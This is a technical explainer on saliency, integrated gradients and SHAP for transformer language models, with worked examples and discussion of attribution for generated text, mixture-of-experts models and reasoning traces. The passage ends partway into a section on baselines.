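# Limits of Saliency, Integrated Gradients and SHAP for Explaining Transformers

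## What do saliency, integrated gradients and SHAP compute?

An input attribution method explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each piece of the input a number meant to express how much that piece contributed to the output. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a model has labelled a film review as negative, for instance, a method might score "dull" at 0.8 and "the" at 0.01. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) likewise defines the task as assigning one score to each input position, with a plus or minus sign if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down.

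The best-known methods are gradient saliency, integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP, none of which was designed with today's language models in mind. Saliency maps for deep networks began with image classifiers in 2013. IG and SHAP both date from 2017, IG as a method for any deep network and SHAP for any predictive model. All three can be applied to the transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, because they require only that the model compute a number from numerical inputs and, for saliency and IG, that this calculation have a derivative.

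### From tokens to logits

A transformer first looks up each input token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that replaces the token, where $d$ is often in the thousands. Each embedding is a row of the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these layers for GPT-like models. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then uses the weights to mix the vectors at those positions. The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both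 blocks add their result to the vector already at the position, so every position carries a running sum, called the residual stream. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the same outline, with a normalisation step before each block and a gated version of the feed-forward network.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. A transformer that classifies text outputs one logit per class instead.

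Attribution methods relate the model's output to its input and treat the whole stack of layers between them as a single function $f$. Here $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ are the embeddings of the $n$ input tokens, and $f(x)$ is the single logit or probability being explained. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the layers, but the result is a property of $f$ alone, and SHAP in its general form only requires running the model. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes the scores as showing "what the model used, not how it was processed internally".

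Even complete knowledge of $f$ would not determine a unique set of scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one prediction can be divided among the input features in infinitely many ways. Each method amounts to a rule for choosing one division.

### Gradients

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its input matters. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this case. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular input a linear function approximates it, whose weights are the derivatives of the output at that input. One backward pass through the network computes them all. The paper takes their absolute values, keeps the largest across each pixel's colour channels, and draws the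 result over the image as a saliency map.

In a transformer the place of the pixel falls to the embedding. The gradient for token $i$ is

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{id}}\right)$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $i$, and $\partial f / \partial x_{ik}$ is the rate at which the output changes when that number moves a little and everything else stays put. The gradient thus has as many entries as the embedding, perhaps several thousand for a single token, and a reader wants one. Saliency usually gets there by taking a norm, a measure of the length of a vector:

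$$s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_p$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution score of token $i$ and $p$ selects the norm. With $p = 1$ the score is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and with $p = 2$ it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found both norms in the literature on text, and also the plain mean of the entries. Since each of these can start from a logit or from a probability, they counted six versions of what other authors simply call the gradient method.

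A norm is never negative, so this kind of saliency cannot show whether a token spoke for the output or against it. Gradient times input restores the sign. It multiplies each derivative by the number it belongs to and adds up the products:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

The idea again comes from linear models, which practitioners debug by looking at the product of each coefficient and its feature's value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the gradient the natural analogue of these coefficients in a deep network.

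The step that reduces a token's gradient vector to a single score is easy to overlook, but it can decide the result. Take a token with the two-dimensional embedding $(1, 2)$ and the gradient $(3, -4)$. The $p = 1$ norm of the gradient is 7 and the $p = 2$ norm is 5. Its mean is $-0.5$, because the two entries nearly cancel. Gradient times input gives $3 - 8 = -5$. A heatmap built on either norm would show a strong influence of unknown direction, one built on the mean would show little influence, and one built on gradient times input would show strong evidence against the output. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) treats the choice between the mean and the $p = 2$ norm as a separate variable to test, because earlier studies had used one or the other.

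### Integrated gradients

Gradients can fail to reflect an input's contribution where a function has flattened out, a problem usually called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

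Their remedy is to measure the slope along the whole way to the input. IG needs a second input for this, the baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradient along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik}(x) = (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

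The number $\alpha$ is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the change in coordinate $k$ of token $i$ from baseline to input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is one half and the change is 2, so IG gives the input a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

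For a real network nobody can solve the integral with pen and paper. A program replaces it by a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik}(x) \approx (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{j}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the true value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Each step requires one gradient computation, so IG with 100 steps takes about 100 times as long as saliency.

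Like the gradient, IG produces a score for every coordinate of every embedding. The usual token score is the signed sum over the coordinates, $s_i = \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{ik}$, as *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes. Bastings and colleagues write the same quantity as a dot product between the averaged gradient and $x_i - x'_i$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, though it corresponds to no actual token. Others use the embedding of a padding or mask token, and the scores depend on the baseline chosen.

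### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP comes from a different tradition, the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley considered a group of players who jointly earn a payoff and worked out how to divide it fairly. A player's contribution is hard to pin down because it depends on who else is already taking part. Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one after another, to note how much the payoff rises or falls when a given player joins, and to average that change over all possible orders of arrival. To explain a prediction, the tokens become the players and the model's output becomes the payoff:

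$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The score of token $i$ is $\phi_i$. $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, and $S$ ranges over every subset of $N$ that excludes token $i$, including the empty set. $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, so the square bracket is the change in output when token $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ when all $n$ tokens are put in random order.

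A transformer has no built-in way to represent an absent token, so someone has to define $v$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. This expectation is hard to compute for most models, so the paper allows two simplifications. The first treats the features as independent, so that the missing ones can be filled with values from the data regardless of which values are present. The second also treats the model as linear, so that a single run with average values for the missing features is enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) adds the option of one fixed reference value for every absent feature. For text, this means running the model with a filler, such as a mask token, in place of each missing token. The filler then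 has the same role as the baseline in IG.

The formula is also hard to compute exactly, because the model must run on each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ tokens. Ten tokens take 1,024 runs and twenty take about a million, which is roughly the most that Sarpong and Commey consider feasible. A paragraph of 100 tokens would take about $10^{30}$ runs.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, avoids this by turning the problem into a regression. It builds on LIME, the method that Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced: LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input. KernelSHAP fits an additive model, one that assigns each token a fixed amount and predicts the output for a subset by adding up the amounts of the tokens in it:

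$$v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the output with no tokens present. The fit minimises the squared error over the subsets, and each subset counts with the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n - |S|)}$$

in which $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of subsets of that size. With four tokens, a subset of one or three tokens has a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two has a weight of 0.125, so the nearly empty and the nearly full subsets count most. For the empty and the full set the weight is infinite, which forces the additive model to match the real one exactly at those two points. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with all subsets included, the best-fitting amounts are the Shapley values themselves.

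KernelSHAP saves computation by leaving most subsets out. It draws a sample of them, favouring those with high weight, runs the model on each and solves the regression on the sample, so its estimate changes from one run to the next. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the calculation 250 times for one prediction about a person's income and compared the results with the true values. Nearly all of the error was random scatter, with almost no systematic bias. They also found that pairing every sampled subset with its complement, the tokens it leaves out, reduces the scatter with little extra computation. Their tests used tables of data with a modest number of columns. A long prompt has many more tokens than those tables had columns, and the original KernelSHAP came with no guidance on how many samples are enough.

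### Completeness, linearity and implementation invariance

Because so many rules are possible, the case for IG and SHAP has rested largely on provable properties. Sundararajan and colleagues took this route because every experimental test they could think of left it unclear whether an odd-looking attribution came from unnatural test inputs, a misbehaving model or a bad method. A proof at least rules out a fault in the method with respect to the property proved.

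*Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

For IG, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the slope along a path gives the total change in output. For Shapley values, it holds because adding the tokens one at a time, in any order, takes the output from $v(\varnothing)$, with no tokens, to $v(N)$, with all of them. The changes have the same sum in every order, so averaging over orders preserves that sum. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It is useful because it gives the scores a unit. If the logit rose by 4 from baseline to input and one token has a score of 3, that token accounts for three quarters of the rise under the method's rule. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, since IG scores whose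 sum is far from the total change suggest that too few steps were used. Saliency has neither advantage, because gradient norms do not generally sum to the change in output.

*Linearity* requires that if $f = a f_1 + b f_2$ for functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ and constants $a$ and $b$, then the scores for $f$ are $a$ times the scores for $f_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $f_2$. IG satisfies this because derivatives and integrals are linear, and the Shapley value does because its formula is a weighted sum of values of $v$. Linearity lets one explain the gap between two logits, such as those of "Paris" and "Rome", by subtracting one set of scores from the other. The raw gradient is also linear, but its norm is not. For example, the gradients $(3, -4)$ and $(-3, 4)$ both have length 5, but their sum has length 0.

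*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks which return the same output for every possible input receive the same scores, however different they are inside. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training can produce different parameter values that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it undesirable for an explanation to depend on which of these values training produced. Gradients satisfy the condition, and so does IG, because it is computed from them. Shapley values also satisfy it if the value function uses only the model's outputs. The condition also means that the scores cannot show differences in how two such networks reach their output.

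Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT both fail this test. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed layer-wise relevance propagation for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output score and distributes it backward layer by layer, using fixed rules that keep the total constant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences backward in a single sweep, so it can find a contribution even where the gradient is zero. Both methods replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general, so the way a network splits up its calculation can affect the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues describe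 two small networks that compute the same function of two inputs but get different scores from both methods.

Some sets of properties also have uniqueness theorems, which did much for the reputation of SHAP and IG. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction with an additive model, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, give a score of zero to features missing from the input, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem takes the value function as given, so treating absent tokens differently leads to a different set of unique scores. For IG, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They then prove that four other sets of axioms each single out IG within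 a class of methods that use a baseline. All such results are subject to a caution from Wang and colleagues that the axioms may be necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

### A linear example

To see how the methods differ in a case small enough to work out by hand, suppose a model's input has two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $f = 2a - b$. For the input $a = 1$, $b = 3$, the output is $2 - 3 = -1$. The baseline is zero for both tokens, which gives an output of 0.

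The derivative is 2 with respect to $a$ and $-1$ with respect to $b$ at every input, so the average derivatives along the IG line are also 2 and $-1$. IG multiplies these by the distances travelled, 1 and 3, which gives $2$ and $-3$. For the Shapley values, we set absent tokens to zero. The output is then 0 with no tokens, 2 with $a$ alone, $-3$ with $b$ alone and $-1$ with both. Adding $a$ first changes the output from 0 to 2, and adding it second changes the output from $-3$ to $-1$. The change is 2 in both orders, so the Shapley value of $a$ is 2. The same steps give $-3$ for $b$.

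| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −3 | −1 |

Token $a$ has the larger gradient, but $b$ has the larger attribution under the other methods. Both results are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token, and the output is twice as responsive to $a$. IG and the Shapley value measure how much each token contributes to the difference between the baseline output and the actual output. Token $b$ contributes more in magnitude because it is three times as far from zero. These contributions add up to $-1$, as completeness requires, while the gradients do not. Gradient times input gives the same values as IG and the Shapley value here because the model is linear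 and the baseline is zero.

For any linear model with weights $w_i$, $\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i (x_i - x'_i)$, the weight times the difference between input and baseline. Lundberg and Lee derive the matching formula for SHAP under independent features, with the feature's average value in place of the baseline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) prints the integrated gradients formula with an extra factor of one half. This is an error, because the derivative of a linear function is the same all along the line from baseline to input, so its average is $w_i$. With the extra factor, the scores in the example would be $1$ and $-1.5$, and their sum would be half the correct value.

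IG and the Shapley value no longer agree once tokens interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first number is always the smaller one, so IG credits it with the whole output of 1. In the Shapley calculation, raising either number alone leaves the output at zero, so each receives half the credit. Although they were arguing for IG, they conceded that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

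## When a model writes text, which output is being explained?

Every formula so far starts from a single number, $f(x)$. A classifier supplies it readily: the model reads a film review once and returns a logit for "negative", and the tokens of the review share the credit. A language model that writes a reply of 200 tokens makes 200 predictions, and its input grows each time, because the model appends every token it writes to the text it reads next. The probability of the whole reply to a prompt $x$ is a product with one factor for each token:

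$$P(\text{reply} \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $T$ is the length of the reply, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the reply tokens before that position. The third token, for example, is an output at step 3 and an input at every later step. Explaining "the output" could mean explaining one factor of this product or all of them, and the tokens given attribution scores may or may not include earlier tokens of the reply.

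Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until someone has made five choices, which together form an "attribution contract":

- the score, meaning the number to divide up, such as a token's logit, probability or log-probability
- what stays fixed, meaning text that the model still reads in full but that the method does not vary (in IG, a fixed token keeps its real embedding along the whole path)
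- the target output, which may be one token, a phrase or the entire reply
- the generation process, which runs from left to right in most language models, while a diffusion language model refines a whole sequence over many rounds
- the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input or of the process that can receive a score

Nguyen's example is a prompt that asks for a French translation of "The dog is black." The model writes "Le chien est noir." At least three questions are possible:

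| Setting | Target | Held fixed | Tokens that can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Span-level | the French sentence | the French sentence | prompt |

In Nguyen's illustration, IG attributes "noir" mostly to "Le chien est" in the local setting and to "black" in the prompt-conditioned setting. Both maps are correct, because the French words make an adjective likely at that point and the English word determines which adjective it is.

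It is a mistake to read the local map as an account of the prompt's influence, and Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model summarises a document and inserts a fact that the document does not contain. A developer runs IG on the invented word, finds most of the attribution on the preceding words of the summary, and concludes that the document had nothing to do with it. This doesn't follow, because the map only shows which tokens helped to predict that word given the summary so far. To learn what in the document led to the invention, the developer has to hold the earlier summary fixed and compute attributions only for the document's tokens. Even these scores only measure the document's contribution given the earlier words. If the sentence went wrong five words before, they don't show how the document contributed to that error.

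### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, using the first 120 questions from the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public collection of factual questions. The model answered each question in at most 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. IG started from an all-zero baseline and explained the logit of each answer token. When every token could receive attribution, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total, measured in absolute values. The question received 25 per cent, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat, much of it to the marker that opens the sequence, which has no content.

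Each token in a 16-token answer has at most 15 answer tokens before it, so a handful of words received slightly more credit than the whole question. The exact split was measured only on short factual answers from one model.

Nguyen then held the earlier answer tokens fixed by setting their baseline to their real embeddings. These tokens score exactly zero because the factor $x_{ik} - x'_{ik}$ in the IG formula is zero for them. The order of the prompt tokens also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.63 between the local and prompt-conditioned settings and nearly half of the top five replaced. This happened because the answer embeddings scale up from zero together with the prompt embeddings in the local setting, but keep their real values along the whole path in the prompt-conditioned setting, which alters the gradients with respect to the prompt.

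Even the choice of score reorders the tokens. Rankings for the logit and the log-probability of the same answer token correlated at 0.57. Their gradients differ because the log-probability depends on the whole vocabulary:

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_{w} p_w \nabla z_w$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of vocabulary token $w$, $p_w$ is its probability, and $y$ is the token to explain. A prompt token that raises all logits equally receives attribution when the score is the logit, but none when it is the log-probability. Attributions for probability and log-probability agreed least, at 0.47, even though the two scores always rise together. Their gradients at any point differ only by the factor $p_y$, so plain saliency would rank the tokens identically for both. IG adds up gradients along the whole path, and using probability as the score gives more weight to points where the model already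 assigns $y$ a high probability.

### Mixture-of-experts models and completeness

The same study found that IG loses completeness on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of the single block in an ordinary transformer. A router scores the experts for each token, selects the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs using weights computed from those scores. The weights vary smoothly with the input, but the selection changes abruptly. As IG moves the embeddings from zero to their real values, the router switches experts, and the output can jump at each switch.

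IG can miss part of a change in output when a function jumps. For example, let $f(x) = x$ for $x$ below one half and $f(x) = x + 1$ from there on. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises by 2. The derivative is 1 everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so IG gives the input a score of 1, only half of the rise. Using more steps does not help, because the gradients on either side of the jump do not reflect it. The proof of completeness relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus, which does not cover functions that jump.

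Nguyen measured the residual, the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. Across 60 of the questions, when the router chose experts anew at every step, the median residual was 56 per cent at 20 steps, 121 per cent at 50 and 47 per cent at 200. Nguyen then froze the routing, so that every step reused the experts chosen for the real input, and the residual fell steadily from 37 per cent at 50 steps to 17 per cent at 200. On a linear model the same code satisfied completeness almost exactly, which makes a programming error unlikely. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, also gave large and erratic residuals. Freezing the routing changed these residuals substantially but did not bring them down to a low level.

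With the routing frozen, IG keeps using the experts chosen for the real input, even at points along its path where the router would have picked others. Its scores therefore describe a slightly different model from the one in use.

Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked text, showed no such erratic pattern. When it generates text, it fixes the order in which it fills in tokens, and IG can replay that order. The residual of its base version fell from 26 per cent at 128 steps to 18 per cent at 256. The two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the difference in results may not be due to the generation process.

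Shapley values can also lose completeness when the model samples its replies. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) has the model write a new reply for each subset of the prompt and uses its similarity to the original reply as the payoff. For the scores to add up, the payoffs of the intermediate subsets must cancel in the Shapley calculation. If the model samples a fresh reply every time a subset comes up, the same subset can have two different payoffs, and the terms no longer cancel. Storing one reply per subset and reusing it restores completeness. Using the probability of a fixed reply as the payoff also avoids the problem, but this measures how likely the original words remain, while regeneration measures what the model would write instead.

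An incomplete attribution may still rank the tokens usefully. Nguyen compared IG's ranking with random ones by removing the highest-scored tokens first (deletion) or restoring them first (insertion) and measuring the target's score. IG did better on 91 per cent of the answer tokens under deletion and on 78 per cent under insertion. The size of the residual was only weakly correlated with success (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). Random order is a weak baseline, so these figures do not establish that the scores are accurate, but they are evidence against discarding a ranking just because its scores have the wrong sum.

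### CAGE and HETA

Researchers have also built attribution methods specifically for generated text. A common way to explain a whole reply is to score each reply token against the prompt and add up the results. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this discards the influence of the reply tokens on one another. Their method, CAGE, first uses a base method such as IG to score every generated token against everything before it, prompt and reply alike. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores behind each generated token sum to 1. The results fill a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the share of the credit for token $i$ that goes to token $j$. CAGE then adds up the influence along all chains of tokens:

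$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ the chains that pass through one intermediate token, and so on.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the reply also has two. The first reply token has attribution scores of 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. The second has scores of 0.2 for $a$, 0.1 for $b$ and 0.7 for the first reply token. If only direct scores are counted, $a$ scores twice as high as $b$ for the second token. CAGE also divides the 0.7 between $a$ and $b$ in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, which raises $a$ to $0.2 + 0.63 = 0.83$ and $b$ to $0.1 + 0.07 = 0.17$.

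Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and measured coverage, meaning how many of the original sentences received a roughly even share of the credit. CAGE did better than simple addition in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40 per cent. The gains were much less consistent with IG as the base method. Coverage rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on the smallest Llama model but fell slightly on both 8-billion-parameter models. In deletion tests on the same problems, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 16 per cent on average.

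These gains depend on strong assumptions. Setting negative scores to zero hides any token that counted against the reply, although Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results worse. Multiplying scores along a chain also assumes that influence passes through a token undivided. In the French example, "chien" may matter to "noir" partly because it is a masculine noun. CAGE would pass that credit back to "dog", although "cat" would have led to the same adjective, since "chat" is also masculine. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction and do not claim that it depicts the model's internal computation.

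Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, keep the local question of what explains the next token and change the way of measuring it. Their score for token $i$ is

$$s_i = M_i\,(\beta H_i + \gamma K_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the information flow that attention carries to the target position, estimated from attention weights and the size of the vectors they transport. $H_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding moves. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. $K_i$ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when a mask replaces the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

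The curvature term is meant to deal with saturation but only partly does so. In Sundararajan and colleagues' one-input network, the output is flat above $x = 1$, so the first and second derivatives are both zero at $x = 2$, and only the masking term could capture the input's effect there.

Pramanik and colleagues report large gains for HETA over nine other methods. On GPT-J 6B, in a test that perturbs the input according to the scores, HETA scored 10.3 on a dataset of long-range word associations, compared with 1.87 for IG. For a second test, they joined a story passage to a science passage that contained the answer to a question, then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the science. HETA scored 4.80 on GPT-J and IG scored −0.34. These values are hard to interpret because, according to the paper, the attributions sum to 1 over the paragraph and HETA's scores are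 never negative, so its difference should not exceed 1. The test also explains only the first token of each answer, when there are no earlier answer tokens to receive attribution, so it does not test for the self-attribution problem. HETA is slower than simpler methods and needs more memory, and for Llama 3.1 70B the researchers computed second derivatives only in the last six layers.

CAGE and HETA are therefore not direct rivals. As Nguyen points out, HETA criticises how other methods answer the local question, while CAGE assigns credit across the whole generation.

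### Reasoning traces

The model's own words matter most in reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-3 8B to find several items scattered through a long text, with and without written reasoning. They explained the answers with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80 per cent to over 90 per cent. The share of relevant input tokens in the top tenth of the ranking fell from 26 per cent to below 10 per cent. That ranking left out the model's own tokens, so the input tokens not only received a smaller share of the attribution but were also ranked less accurately.

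Part of the cause is that the method treats the written reasoning as fixed text. The prompt affects the answer directly, because the model can attend to it while answering, and indirectly, because it shaped the reasoning that the answer draws on. A gradient from the answer to the prompt captures the direct effect but misses much of the indirect one, because varying the prompt's embeddings cannot change the words of the fixed reasoning.

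Pan and colleagues address this with FlashTrace, which works backwards in stages. It first attributes the answer to the reasoning, then uses those scores as weights to attribute the important reasoning tokens to what came before them. It also handles a whole span of tokens in one pass, whereas IG can take over 10 hours to explain 5,000 generated tokens. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, which are language models that act over many turns of a conversation. Ordinary attribution gave any credit to fewer than 20 per cent of the true source turns once they were two links back from the target, while recursive tracing credited more than 50 per cent at every distance.

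A different solution is to make the reasoning part of the target. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, compare two runs over the same stored response, one with the original prompt $x$ and one with a prompt $x'$ in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the words to be explained:

$$\Delta F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\big]$$

DeltaTrace divides $\Delta F$ among the replaced tokens. At each operation in the network, it uses the ratio of the actual change in output to the actual change in input, where IG and saliency use derivatives. The resulting signed scores add up to $\Delta F$. On Qwen3-8B, on tasks that required finding two hidden items, the top tenth of its ranking recovered 67 per cent of the relevant tokens, against 46 per cent for FlashTrace. With eight items, the figures were 14 and 8 per cent. Because every token of the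 response contributes to the sum being explained, a prompt token may score highly in a long trace for making the reasoning likely, whether or not that reasoning decided the answer.

A separate question is which parts of the reasoning decided the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls this thought attribution. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) used IG to score the tokens of a trace for their effect on the answer and found that 30 to 40 per cent of the segments held 80 per cent of the attribution. They preferred IG to removing one segment at a time because removing an early step often changes little when later text still contains its result.

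In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace off after every sentence, made the model answer at once and recorded its confidence, rather than computing attribution scores. Typically a single sentence produced most of the rise in confidence, well before the trace ended. For one Gemma model it came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. They then altered a fifth of the numbers in traces by gpt-oss-20b. The answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs when the changes came after that sentence, and in 61 per cent when they came before it. The comparison somewhat favours the later changes, because those runs kept the earlier reasoning intact. The sample was also selective, since it included only traces in which reasoning had improved the answer. Even so, the result is a reason for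 caution about attribution over a finished trace, where a late sentence that merely repeats the answer can look important because it predicts the answer so well.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which one reasoning step can cause another: inside the model, across the different traces it might have written, and within one fixed trace. The paper's method works at the third level. It removes pieces of the prompt and the reasoning and measures how the probability of each later piece changes. Reliance on the prompt was high at the start of the trace, declined, and rose again between about half and four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the later rise reflects the model checking its answer against the question, but they have not tested this.

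Studying the second level requires generating new text. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaces a sentence with one of different meaning, lets the model continue from there, and compares the final answers over 100 continuations. The most influential sentences were typically those in which the model made a plan or backtracked. This procedure takes far more computation than scoring a fixed trace, but it lets the later reasoning change in response to the earlier step.

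## How much does the choice of baseline change the scores?

Measuring a sentence's importance by replacing it requires choosing a replacement, and IG and SHAP require the same choice for every token. Both divide up the difference in output between the real input and a reference, so the scores depend on what the reference puts in each token's place. Black pixels are at least a plausible way to represent missing information in an image, but text has no equivalent, because a blank still takes up a position and the model processes whatever vector fills it.

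Suppose a model's output is $f = 3a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the one-number embeddings of two tokens. For the input $(1, 1)$ the output is 4. IG gives different scores from two different baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness holds both times, since $4 - 0 = 4$ and $4 - 3 = 1$. Token $a$ has three times the weight of $b$, but it scores zero with the second baseline because its embedding equals its baseline value. For the same reason, IG with an all-black baseline assigns zero to every black pixel, even if the object in the picture is black. Nguyen used this effect to keep answer tokens from receiving attribution.

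### Zero, padding, mask and average embeddings

Four baselines are common for text, and each rests on a different assumption:

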